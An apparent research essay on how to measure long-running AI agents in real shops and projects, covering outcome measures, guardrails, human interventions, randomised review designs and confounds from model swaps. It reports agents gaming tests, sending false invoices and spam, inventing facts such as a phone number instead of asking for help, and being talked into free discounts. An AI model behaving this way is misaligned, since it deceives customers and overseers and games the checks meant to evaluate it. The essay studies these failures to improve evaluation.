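In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, called the project a milestone for the industry but compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner also thought some design choices suggested that the agents had worked towards passing tests rather than towards a general solution. This weakens the 99% figure as a proxy for quality, because after two weeks of working against test suites, agents can do well on them without handling other programs as well.

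The second project was a web browser that Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build in a week. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) recalls predicting that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces Willison's reaction that the prediction might have been off by three years. But when Willison tried the browser, the name on its tab was garbled and Google's home page had badly styled buttons.

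Kapoor and colleagues conclude that researchers should say explicitly which capability they are measuring and which claims would follow from success. If Carlini and Lin had both begun by saying that they were testing whether agents can stay productive on a long, well-specified project, the complaints about slow code and ugly buttons would still have been true, but they would not have been about the capability being tested.

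### How the candidate measures fail

Money is easy to audit, but a total doesn't show how the agent got it. All seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test made no revenue, so revenue could not separate them. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, had invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it never did. If a single recipient had paid before the company voided the invoices, that agent would have had the highest revenue of the seven. Whether a total counts as good also depends on the comparison. GPT-6 Astra's average of about $15,500 in Vending-Bench 2 is 31 times what it started with, but about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach.

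Milestones, such as a first sale or an approved app, are easy to check and useful for early warning, but they can hide large differences in quality and size. Four of Claude's five MMM-Bench businesses made a sale, but two of those made only about $44 in combined revenue.

Researchers can use finer milestones when software can score work in progress. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to score separate stages of research tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 scored higher for producing changes that worked (0.958 to 0.889), while Gemini scored higher for keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 to 0.858). A shop has no software that can score its progress this way every hour.

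**Time until failure** suits questions about how long an agent can keep working. Many runs end before the agent fails, so researchers know only that it lasted at least a certain time. Leaving these runs out wastes information, and treating them as failures makes the agent look worse than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each run for as long as researchers observed it. On each day with a failure, it multiplies the estimated survival rate by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of runs that fail that day and n is the number still under observation just before.

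In a hypothetical trial of five shops, one fails on day 20, the organisers close one on day 30 because the building is sold, one fails on day 50, and two are still open on day 90. The estimated chance of lasting 90 days is (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/3), or about 53%. This estimate is valid only if early stops are unrelated to how the agent was doing, but Bottleneck Labs wrote that it was not impressed enough with its agent to run it for longer than 24 hours. If organisers stop the worst runs early, the method overestimates how long agents last.

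**Interventions per hour** depend heavily on which hours researchers count. CRUX #1 had five interventions in ten days, or one every 48 hours, but the agent spent nearly all of that time waiting for Apple. The rate also depends on how researchers classify each intervention. A low rate can be a bad sign. Faisal reports that in MMM-Bench, Astra asked for human help 21 times. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form.

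**Harm counts** include damage that financial measures miss, but they need a defined unit and a measure of opportunity. Bottleneck Labs counted 2,797 spam emails, but a count of people who received spam, or of decisions to send it, would have been much smaller. Muse, another of the seven models, slept for more than 40 of the 72 hours and couldn't send spam during that time. Harms per active hour would be a fairer measure, with each type reported separately because a false invoice is worse than an unwanted email.

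**Expert ratings** can cover aspects of quality that automated measures miss, especially if the experts don't know whether a model produced the work, or which one. Lattner knew that a model had written the compiler, and calling it a "milestone" makes sense only with that knowledge. A blind reviewer could still have compared the compiler with a student project. Experts are expensive, they disagree, and they can often tell from the work where it came from, so researchers should have at least two people rate each item and ask them afterwards to guess its origin.

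**Success per dollar** accounts for cost, but it favours cheap, mediocre work. In the runs by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at about $90 per task, and LongCat-2.0 averaged 0.572 at about $4. LongCat achieved roughly 18 times as much per dollar, but it came sixth out of seven on performance, and several worse solutions do not add up to one that scores 0.739. It is better to compare agents at the same budget, or to report success and cost side by side. Even the cost may be uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues put Cursor's browser at about 3 billion tokens, while Cursor's own post, which Willison quotes, gives a figure in the trillions, perhaps because it includes other attempts.

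### One headline measure and a few guardrails

Because each measure fails in a different way, researchers may want to combine several into a composite, usually a weighted sum. This gives a single ranking that takes every measure into account.

When a score combines several measures, the choice of weights can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose MMM-Bench had scored agents on average profit plus a bonus of w dollars for each sale. Claude averaged 2.2 sales per business and lost $113 more than Astra, so it would come first if w were above about $51 and second if w were below that. Claude's average sale brought in $63, so a bonus above or below $51 would be easy to defend.

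A composite score also lets an agent offset harm with profit. If each false invoice subtracts 10 points and each $100 of profit adds 5, an agent can gain a net 5 points by sending one false invoice for $300 that somebody pays.

A safer design has one headline measure and a few guardrails, which are measures with limits. If the agent crosses a limit, the researchers do not call the run a success, however high the headline figure, but they still report that figure unchanged. Limits are judgement calls too, but readers can ignore a limit they disagree with, whereas they can't easily remove a weight from a composite. If MMM-Bench had required at least one sale, Astra would have failed and Claude would have come first. Adding this rule now would be another way of picking the winner, so researchers need to set guardrails before they see results.

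An experiment should use few guardrails because each can raise a false alarm. If an agent that behaves acceptably has an independent 5% chance of breaching each one, it has a 14% chance of breaching at least one of three and a 40% chance of breaching at least one of ten.

### A measurement sheet for a three-month shop

Suppose a team gives an agent a small shop for 90 days. The team wants to measure the agent's ability to run the shop profitably and honestly, with people doing only the physical work. It could write the following sheet.

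| Role | Measure and unit | Time window | Data source | Rule for missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Net profit in dollars, after rent, wages and model usage, with unsold stock at its resale value | Days 1–90, plus 30 days for refunds and late bills | Bank statements, invoices and an outsider's stock count | Report the profit under the best and worst plausible values |
| Guardrail | Late or short wage payments, in number (limit: 0) | Every payday | Payroll records, checked with the staff | Count a payment without a record as late |
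| Guardrail | False statements to customers, suppliers or officials, in number (limit: 0 in the sample) | 300 messages drawn at random from the 90 days | The full log, read by two people who don't know which model ran the shop | Count a missing message as false |
| Guardrail | Human time spent on the agent's decisions, in minutes per week (limit: 60) | Each week | A diary in which staff note times as they go | Use the highest week on record |
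| Description | Time until the agent runs out of money, in days | Days 1–90 | Bank statements | If the team stops early, record "at least n days" and the reason |
| Description | Quality of the shop, from 1 to 7 | Days 30, 60 and 90 | Three retail managers who rate photos and price lists, mixed with those of human-run shops | Give the number of ratings and fill in nothing |

Missing records count against the agent on the guardrails, so the team can't improve its result by losing them. The sample has 300 messages because, if none of them contains a false statement, the 95% upper bound on the share of false messages in this run is about 1%. If the team closes the shop before day 90, it still subtracts the rent for the remaining days from the profit.

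An agent that did nothing in this shop would still lose money. If the rent is $5,000 a month, keeping the shop closed for three months loses $15,000, so an agent that loses $9,000 has done better than one that did nothing. Before the shop opens, the team should calculate the loss from doing nothing, and date and publish the whole sheet.

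## Human intervention during a run

An intervention is any human action during a run that changes what the agent knows, can do or goes on to do. Watching the agent is not an intervention, and neither is setting up its computer beforehand. A literal reading of this definition includes a customer who haggles over the price of a drink. Most studies count only their own staff's actions, and they should state this because bystanders can also help an agent finish its task.

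Interventions differ in how much they weaken the claim that the agent did the task itself.

| Kind | What a person does | What a later success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | States the task, or changes it midway | The agent did the task, though a midway change makes it a different one |
| Repairing infrastructure | Fixes or restarts software or hardware | The model could do the task, but the whole system needed upkeep |
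| Human-only step | Does what a law, a platform or the study reserves for people | The agent did the rest |
| Hint | Offers information or a suggestion | The agent could use the information, but perhaps not find it |
| Correction | Points out a mistake | The agent could fix the mistake, but had not noticed it |
| Veto | Blocks an action the agent proposed | The person deserves some credit for the absence of harm |
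| Rescue | Takes over, or changes the conditions to keep a failing run going | The agent and the person succeeded together |

A total count of human interventions does not show what role each one played. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for automated materials research, sorts interventions by role. The four in its case study were one initial specification and three corrections to things such as a simulation's set-up.

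If a person rescues an agent during a run, a later success is still assisted, even if the agent finishes alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives an example in which a robot misses a mug, a person corrects it by remote control, and the robot then continues by itself, and it treats the whole episode as assisted.

### The five interventions in CRUX #1

Before CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs to find faults in the scaffold. They stopped before submitting anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so the dry runs couldn't reveal problems in the submission and review stages, which were the point of the experiment.

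In the main run, the researchers checked on the agent once a day, and it could ask them for help. They intervened five times, as Kapoor and colleagues explain in a footnote to the essay version. The researchers attributed four of these interventions to Apple's requirements or their own infrastructure. A person had to log in to the developer account, approve the app's release as Apple's policy required, and handle dialogs that Apple deliberately stops software from clicking, such as two-factor authentication. OpenClaw, the scaffold, also crashed once and needed a manual restart.

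Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent only for the fifth intervention, when it couldn't find credentials it had already received. A team member suggested reusing them and completing the two-factor check. The agent searched its memory briefly, then found an access key in the expected hidden folder and used it to resume monitoring the app without signing in. It never followed the suggestion, so a prompt to look again might have worked as well. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a failure of memory management, not a gap in capability. That seems right about the cause, but keeping track of credentials is part of getting an app through a ten-day process.

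Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgment call. That classification makes sense for a claim about the model, Claude Opus 4.6. But they kept OpenClaw mostly at its default settings so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and a typical user would have had to restart it too. For a claim about the whole agent, the crash should count, which raises the reported number of avoidable interventions from one to two.

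The "unavoidable" interventions also matter for assessing the risk of app-store spam. Spammers must complete Apple's human-only steps too, which limits how many apps one person can submit.

### When asking for help costs points

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that they would judge it on unnecessary requests for human input. To keep it from being too reluctant to ask, they also told it that it could freely delegate some things, such as CAPTCHAs. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent entered a number reserved for fiction instead of asking for one, though it did ask about the credentials in the same run.

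The researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged inventing facts instead of asking, but one run can't confirm it. Suppose an agent loses one point for asking and five points if researchers discover that it invented a fact. If they discover one invention in ten, the average penalty for inventing is half a point, half the penalty for asking. The daily checks missed the invented phone number, which was found only in a later review of the log.

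Any study that rewards a low number of interventions has this problem. Not penalizing necessary requests would help, as would reporting invented facts alongside the number of requests. Running the same task several times with and without the warning about unnecessary requests would show whether the warning caused the problem.

Another option is to divide the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions, as *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on AI agents in chemistry, suggests. An agent can't improve this ratio by not asking for help, because the study's design fixes the checkpoints. However, the ratio doesn't count hints or rescues.

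### The AI Village with and without its viewers

In the AI Village's first months, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafting a thank-you email to donors and making up the address. A human had to explain that debugging would not make the address work. Other viewers got agents to watch cat videos or give maths lessons in Spanish. Staff also intervened, for example by urging agents to stop writing documents and do something else. During this period, the agents raised $1,984 for charity in 30 days, but the total doesn't show whether the chat helped more than it distracted.

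AI Digest closed the chat to humans once newer agents could manage without their help. Binksmith dates the open period from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in the review of 2025 that no humans were in the chat from July onwards. Researchers should check the transcripts before describing results from that summer as autonomous.

Human intervention continued after the chat closed. According to Binksmith, staff typically send a message with the new goal and then one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. They step in to fix technical faults, to explain something they forgot to tell the agents, or sometimes because the agents have drifted far from the goal. Often they let the drift continue to see what happens. This selective intervention is a sensible way to explore, but it makes the Village a poor source for estimating how far agents drift when left alone. The survey by Kapoor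 and colleagues nevertheless lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only".

Staff can also veto unsolicited messages. Before contacting people who haven't written to them first, agents must submit the recipient and the content for approval, and staff approve only messages that would provide substantial value to the recipient. AI Digest added this step because agents often overestimated that value. In 2025, Tekofsky reports, Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing made-up claims. Because of the veto, the emails that people receive are no longer good evidence of the agents' own judgment. The agents' requests, including the denied ones, are better evidence, although agents may learn from denials what staff want to see.

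In 2026 the Village repeated its charity goal with newer models, a similar number of hours and a closed chat, and the agents raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a less excited audience, because viewers had been the main source of donations, and partly to the fading novelty of AI fundraisers. The new agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. The people in the chat had been both helpers and potential donors, so the difference of about $1,500 between the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of their advice.

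### Help and the upper limit of ability

Kapoor and colleagues defend intervention as a way to find the most that an agent can do. Clearing an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA lets them see how the agent handles the later steps, and an agent that needs a little help with a task today may soon be able to do it alone.

When people intervene during a run, nobody can say whether the result is their achievement or the agent's. Kapoor and colleagues accept this as a limitation, and their survey includes an example. Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the task. One of them succeeded with human guidance. The guided run shows what a researcher and an agent can do together, but it would be misleading as evidence of what the agent can do alone.

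Restarting a crashed program gives the agent no information about how to do its task, but a hint might contain the hardest part of the solution. Researchers can freely help with obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, as long as they decide beforehand which obstacles those are.

Human help also makes an agent's failure more convincing evidence of its limits, as long as the help doesn't hurt the agent's performance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The team fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours to test the upper limit of what the agents could do, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The graders still rejected both of the agents' papers. Without the extension, readers could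 have attributed the rejections to the deadline.

Kirgis and colleagues also say that the agents completed all of the engineering without human help. They treat the bug fix as logistics, and the other two interventions came after the engineering. But the bug was the one technical barrier that the agents failed to overcome, so a stricter reader could say that the agents completed nearly all of the engineering without help.

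The number of interventions depends on what researchers count. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading long logs, reports 57 operator messages in a single run of this kind with Claude Opus 4.7. Many may have been routine, and readers can't compare "57 messages" in one report with "three interventions" in another.

### Why helped and unhelped moments are not comparable

Researchers may want to know whether their help made a difference. Comparing how the agent did with and without help gives the wrong answer, because people mostly help when things are going badly.

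Suppose an agent reaches 100 moments when staff could intervene. At 80 of them it is doing well and succeeds 90% of the time without help. At the other 20 it is in trouble, and succeeds 20% of the time alone or 50% with help. If staff help at exactly those 20 moments, the success rate is 50% with help and 90% without. Comparing these two rates suggests that help lowered success by 40 percentage points, although it raised success by 30 percentage points in the cases where staff gave it.

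If staff step in mostly when an agent is in trouble, their help will look less effective than it is. Comparing only troubled moments, with and without help, would correct this if the log recorded everything that made staff step in. It rarely does, since a person may act on a hunch about a screenshot. If staff instead help only agents that have nearly finished, their help will look more effective than it is.

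### Randomising interventions within a run

A coin flip removes the problem, because it doesn't depend on how the agent is doing. In November 2026, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, proposed flipping one repeatedly within each run:

1. Before the experiment, the researchers define the points at which an intervention is possible, such as every time the agent proposes to use a tool.
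2. At each point, the software freezes the proposal and records the history so far.
3. A coin flip decides between intervening and letting the agent proceed.
4. The agent continues to the next such point, where there is a new flip.
5. At the end, the researchers record the outcome of the whole run.

In two of the three experiments, the intervention came from a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which reviewed the proposed action and could approve it, replace it or ask the user a question. The same design would work with human reviewers.

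The data can answer three different causal questions. Take a customer-service agent that proposes to cancel an order.

- **Effect with later flips:** how much does reviewing this proposal change the expected outcome if coin flips still decide all later reviews?
- **Effect without later help:** how much does reviewing it change the outcome if nobody reviews anything afterwards?
- **Policy gain:** how much better is it to review every cancellation, and nothing else, than never to review at all?

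Sawarni and colleagues call the first two quantities "blips". For a history h and a rule π that governs later interventions, the blip is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h],

where Y(1; π) is the outcome with an intervention now and Y(0; π) the outcome without one. The policy gain is V(review cancellations) − V(never review), where V is the expected outcome of following a rule for the whole run. Adding up the blips does not generally give the policy gain, because each review can change which proposals the agent makes later.

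All three quantities depend on four assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the one the assigned interventions produce. Given the recorded history, the assignment must be unrelated to how the run would otherwise turn out, which the coin flip guarantees. Every choice under study must have had some chance of occurring. One run must not affect another, an assumption that would be doubtful for two shops with the same customers.

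To estimate the effect with later flips, Sawarni and colleagues first fit a statistical model on other runs. For each decision it predicts the outcome with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). The decision then gets the score

m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e),

where Y is the actual outcome, A is 1 if there was a review and 0 if not, and e is the probability of a review, here one half. The score starts with the predicted difference and corrects it by the error in whichever prediction the run tested. Because the researchers know e exactly, the average score is unbiased even when the predictions are bad. Good predictions just make it more precise.

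The other two quantities are harder to estimate because the researchers have to remove the effects of later reviews from the outcome. This requires a formula for how a review's effect depends on the history. If the formula is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too, even with the coin flips.

In simulated customer service, with 2,280 runs per agent, reviews had positive estimated effects for an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, both when it looked up information and when it changed records. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped. Sawarni and colleagues also tested nine review policies directly, with 456 new runs each. For each policy, the direct estimate and the estimate from the formula were both positive, and their 95% intervals overlapped.

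In a simulated phone environment, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to one timestamp tool raised the score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). This result may be due to chance, because the study examined 49 groups of actions, and on average two or three of 49 such intervals would exclude zero even if reviews had no effect anywhere. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial.

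The remaining experiment randomised harmful interventions. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The harmful note increased violations by 5.7 percentage points when at least 80% of the tests passed, but by only 0.3 points when fewer than half did. The effect also seemed larger after the fifth failure (9.4 points) than after the first (3.3 points), though the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

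A field experiment with a single run has many decisions but only one final outcome, so it can't copy this design directly, but it could use a short-term outcome instead. For example, whenever an agent in the AI Village has been stuck for 20 minutes, a coin flip could decide whether staff send a hint or wait another hour, and the outcome would be whether the agent is making progress again by the end of that hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 20% to 50%, staff would need about 40 occasions with a hint and 40 without, if the occasions were independent. At one to four occasions a week, that would take 20 to 80 weeks. Staff should randomise only where either choice is acceptable, and not when an agent is about to send a fraudulent invoice, for instance.

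### The intervention record

Most studies won't randomise, but any study can keep a good record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that two AI incident databases omit how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, and whether anybody could undo the outcome. *Physical AI* recommends recording what the system proposed and what it did. The record below combines these fields with the distinctions above, using an invented entry from a shop that ran for three months.

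| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time, and actions since the last human input | Day 41, 14:10; 1,312 actions |
| Autonomy at the time | The agent orders stock without approval |
| Trigger | The agent asked for help |
| Situation | It could not find the wholesaler's password |
| What the agent proposed | Ordering from a dearer supplier |
| Who intervened, and the kind of intervention | Shop assistant; hint |
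| Exact words or action | "Check your notes from day 2." |
| What the agent did next | Found the password and ordered from the wholesaler |
| Reversible? | Yes, until the wholesaler ships the order |
| Avoidable, and why? | Yes, because the agent already had the password |
| Second person's classification | Hint; avoidable |

Staff should also record when they refuse a request, or when they consider stepping in but decide not to. Without those records, nobody can compare the moments when staff helped with similar moments when they didn't.

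When a classification is debatable, the study can report its result both ways. CRUX #1 would then report one avoidable intervention if the crash was an infrastructure problem and two if the agent caused it, along with five occasions on which the agent needed a person.

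## Changes to models, tools and prompts during a study

Staff often change the agent during a study by installing a newer model, rewriting the prompt or adding a tool. If results then improve, people tend to credit the newer model. They may be right, but the improvement alone is poor evidence because other things that changed at the same time, called confounds, could explain it instead.

### Project Vend's better second phase

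After its loss-making first phase, Project Vend's agent Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The argument "profit rose after the upgrade, so the upgrade raised profit" needs four premises:

1. Profit was higher after the upgrade, measured in the same way.
2. The improvement began after the upgrade.
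3. The team changed nothing else that affects profit.
4. If the team had changed nothing at all, profit would have stayed the same.

Profit almost certainly rose, but Anthropic's chart adds up profit from all locations, and new machines can increase the total even if no machine does better than before. Profit margin is a better measure because it doesn't automatically grow with the number of machines.

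There were two model upgrades, and the business stabilised before it improved. This gradual recovery fits a series of small improvements at least as well as a jump caused by one new model. Anthropic also says the phases were not cleanly separated because it kept changing the system throughout, so the study does not allow a simple before-and-after comparison.

The premise that nothing else changed is false.

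| | First phase | Added or changed in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Instructions | Make a profit by stocking popular products | Research prices and delivery times before making an offer |
| Records | The agent's own notes | Customer records, and a stock list that always shows what each item cost |
| Web access | Search | A browser for comparing suppliers |
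| Payment | No payment links | Payment links, so the agent could collect money before ordering |
| Agents | One | A manager and a merchandise designer |
| Equipment | No engraving machine | A laser etcher for tungsten cubes |
| Locations | San Francisco | A second San Francisco machine, New York and London |

Several of these changes could have raised profit without a better model. An agent that can see what it paid for a tungsten cube is less likely to sell it at a loss. Anthropic lists the compulsory research procedure among the most effective changes and says the research tools also helped a lot. That judgment is more convincing than timing alone because the procedure visibly led to higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times. But it doesn't show how much of the profit came from the procedure and how much from the model carrying it out.

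Anthropic later gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* the set-ups from both phases to test. This removed the difference in customers, but the reporters were trying to break the agents, and the set-ups still differed in model and tools.

### Four other explanations for a rise

Simultaneous changes are the most obvious threat in Project Vend. Statistics can't separate the effects of two changes that always occur together, such as a new model and a new prompt introduced on the same day at every machine. To separate them, researchers need a period or a machine with only one of the changes.

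An outside event can affect the shop even when the team has not changed the system. For example, the shop may sell more cold drinks in a hot month. Such an event would also affect a nearby shop whose agent stayed the same, so comparing the two shops can reveal it.

Customers also change their behavior as they get used to the agent, usually gradually. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so even an unchanged Claudius might have lost less money. A comparison shop can reveal this effect only if its customers have had about as much experience with the agent. Introducing the old version to new customers would also help detect it, because they would presumably start asking for discounts again.

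When a team makes a change because results have been unusually bad, the next results tend to be better even if the change has no effect, because the same bad luck is unlikely to repeat in full. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a shop's weekly profit varies at random around $0, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100, and the team replaces the model after any week with a loss of more than $100. Those weeks have an average loss of about $153, and the weeks that follow them average $0. Replacing the model therefore appears to raise weekly profit by about $153 on average, even if the new model is no better.

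The effect is smaller for longer periods, because lucky and unlucky weeks partly cancel out. Anthropic redesigned the shop after a bad month rather than a bad week, though the craze for tungsten cubes may have made that month worse than usual. A team can avoid the problem by setting an upgrade's date in advance or by leaving the bad period that prompted the upgrade out of the comparison.

### Andon Café replaces Gemini with GPT

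The café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with a manager, Mona, that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Around the beginning of June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and it announced the change about a month later. According to Andon Labs, Gemini over-ordered, was easy to fool, and lost $6,000 before fixed costs, spending $15,000 with suppliers and taking in $9,000.

At a conference that day, Petersson showed a chart of profit improving modestly after the switch. GPT seemed to be better, but he said the environment was "so messy that it's very hard to tell".

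Gemini ran the café while newspapers were writing about it, which brought in unusual customers and deals. According to PYMNTS, one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. Gemini's period also included the opening, and Daily Sabah reported that much of the early spending went on one-time set-up costs. Even if the chart leaves out some of those costs, GPT took over a café that was already open and stocked.

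The publicity probably raised revenue under Gemini, while the opening raised spending, so the two confounds affect profit in opposite directions. Customer numbers give a very different impression from profit. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) put daily customers at 50 to 80 soon after the opening. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue. The end of the novelty is a likelier explanation for the drop than the replacement of Gemini, although customer numbers alone might make the replacement look like a disaster.

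The cause of the change in Mona's behaviour is also hard to establish. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista describes a manager who used to be flexible but now counts stock down to the box and asks why a table didn't order cinnamon buns. The barista thinks the new model is the reason, but the café's balance had also fallen from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 (about $1,700), which would give a manager running on any model good reason to count stock closely.

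The café's emails are better evidence about the models than its profits are. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply it. Petersson reports that GPT was much harder to manipulate and that it refused to give an influencer with 17,000 followers anything for free. Handling a discount request is much the same task in April as in June, so the publicity matters less here. But these are only a few examples, and the discount was part of the reason Andon Labs replaced Gemini, so regression to the mean is a concern.

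Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has also changed models. Its dashboard for 4 March to 22 June lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in succession. The total revenue of $17,194 and model costs of $15,744 therefore combine the results of three models, and each new model took over the stock and reputation left by the one before.

### A changing cast in the AI Village

Replacing an agent in the AI Village also changes the conditions for the others, because the agents all talk to each other. The Village hosted a total of 19 models during 2025, and the number of agents had grown to 11 by the end of the year. Its running hours, chat rules and staff guidance to agents also changed.

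The staff's choice of which agents to remove can also raise the group's average performance without any agent improving. Tekofsky writes that the staff retire agents that can't use the tools, such as Grok 4, or that keep derailing the others, such as o3. If four agents score 2, 6, 6 and 6 on some measure of success, removing the weakest raises the average from 5 to 6. The remaining agents may also score higher individually because they no longer receive o3's false information.

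Part of the Village's improvement during 2025 could have come from these changes, although newer models were very probably the main cause. Comparing agents in the same week is safer than comparing agents from spring with agents from winter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed for months while other agents joined and left, so its results can serve as a reference. If it also gets faster, something other than the newest model has probably changed. Retired agents can return with their memory intact, so staff could also bring o3 back for a randomly chosen week and see whether the other agents slow down.

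### Changes made by the provider

Most agents send requests to their model through a company's API, and the company can change the system that answers those requests during a study. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The system includes the model, safety filters, hidden instructions and the routing of requests.

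A model can change during a study without its name changing if researchers use an alias, which is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. For example, the alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024 and has pointed to several versions. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names, but only five documented names that fix one version, and only two published a central list of what their aliases pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents.

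To measure how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) checked 189 model endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of the endpoints. The yearly rate per endpoint was about one at several hosting companies and 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random once a year on average, a 90-day study has a 22% chance of including at least one. At Fireworks' rate, the chance is 42%.

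Most of these endpoints belonged to companies that host other developers' models, so the rates may not apply to Claude or GPT. The method also detects changes in software and hardware, some of which would not noticeably affect a shop.

Faults and mistakes can change an agent too. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the platform X got a version with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An agent that depended on that version could have suddenly behaved differently even though the research team had changed nothing.

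A provider can also withdraw a model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o, o3 and other models without warning when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users suspected that an invisible model picker was sending their questions to cheaper models. Anyone running a study through the ChatGPT website would have lost the old model and been unsure which one had replaced it.

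### What researchers can do, and what it costs

The simplest protection is to pin the model by requesting an exact, dated version instead of an alias. This takes almost no effort at first, but the agent misses later improvements, and a study with a three-year lease may well outlast the version. Pinning also doesn't stop the provider from changing filters or hardware. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can freeze nearly everything, but they have to pay for the hardware and accept a somewhat weaker model.

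Researchers can check a pinned model for changes by regularly sending it the same request. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities the model assigned to several possible tokens. They average these values over repeated requests and compare one period with another. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

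Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can noticeably change how often each appears. Those prompts have to be found separately for each endpoint, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all models.

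Every study should keep a change log that records the old and new versions of whatever changed, the time, the reason, and any known outside events. Each entry takes a few minutes. The log can't separate the effects of changes made on the same day, but without it researchers can't list the possible explanations for a shift in the agents' behavior.

With a change log and enough weekly results, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which compares results after a change with the trend before it. For profit y in week t and a change after week T, the usual model is

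y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D + error,

where D is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The existing trend is b, the jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. Suppose profit was already rising by $10 a week as customers stopped asking for discounts. With ten weeks on each side, average profit will be $100 higher after an upgrade that does nothing. The time series correctly estimates both c and d as zero. However, it relies on the old trend continuing, and it gives the upgrade credit for anything else that happened in the same week.

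Making changes one at a time helps separate their effects, but it is slow. Project Vend's second phase had at least ten changes. Testing each for four weeks would have taken at least 40 weeks, and customers would have kept learning about the agent during that time. Separate tests can also miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. For example, a browser might help only the newer model.

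A parallel copy that keeps the old system is better because it runs through the same season and news. For a real shop, this requires a second lease and knowingly running an agent that may be worse. Andon Labs has tried a cheaper version by copying an agent's real history and environment at a chosen moment and continuing in simulation. It used this method to replay a listener's request for a Nazi-era marching song, which a Gemini agent had played on its radio station. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The method compares the models fairly on one decision, but it would work less well for comparing a month's profit because the customers after the copying point are simulated.

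Teams with several sites can introduce a change at one site after another, in random order. An outside event that affects all sites in the same week then won't look like the effect of the change. However, the last site keeps the old system for months, and the method requires that agents at different sites not share notes or a manager.

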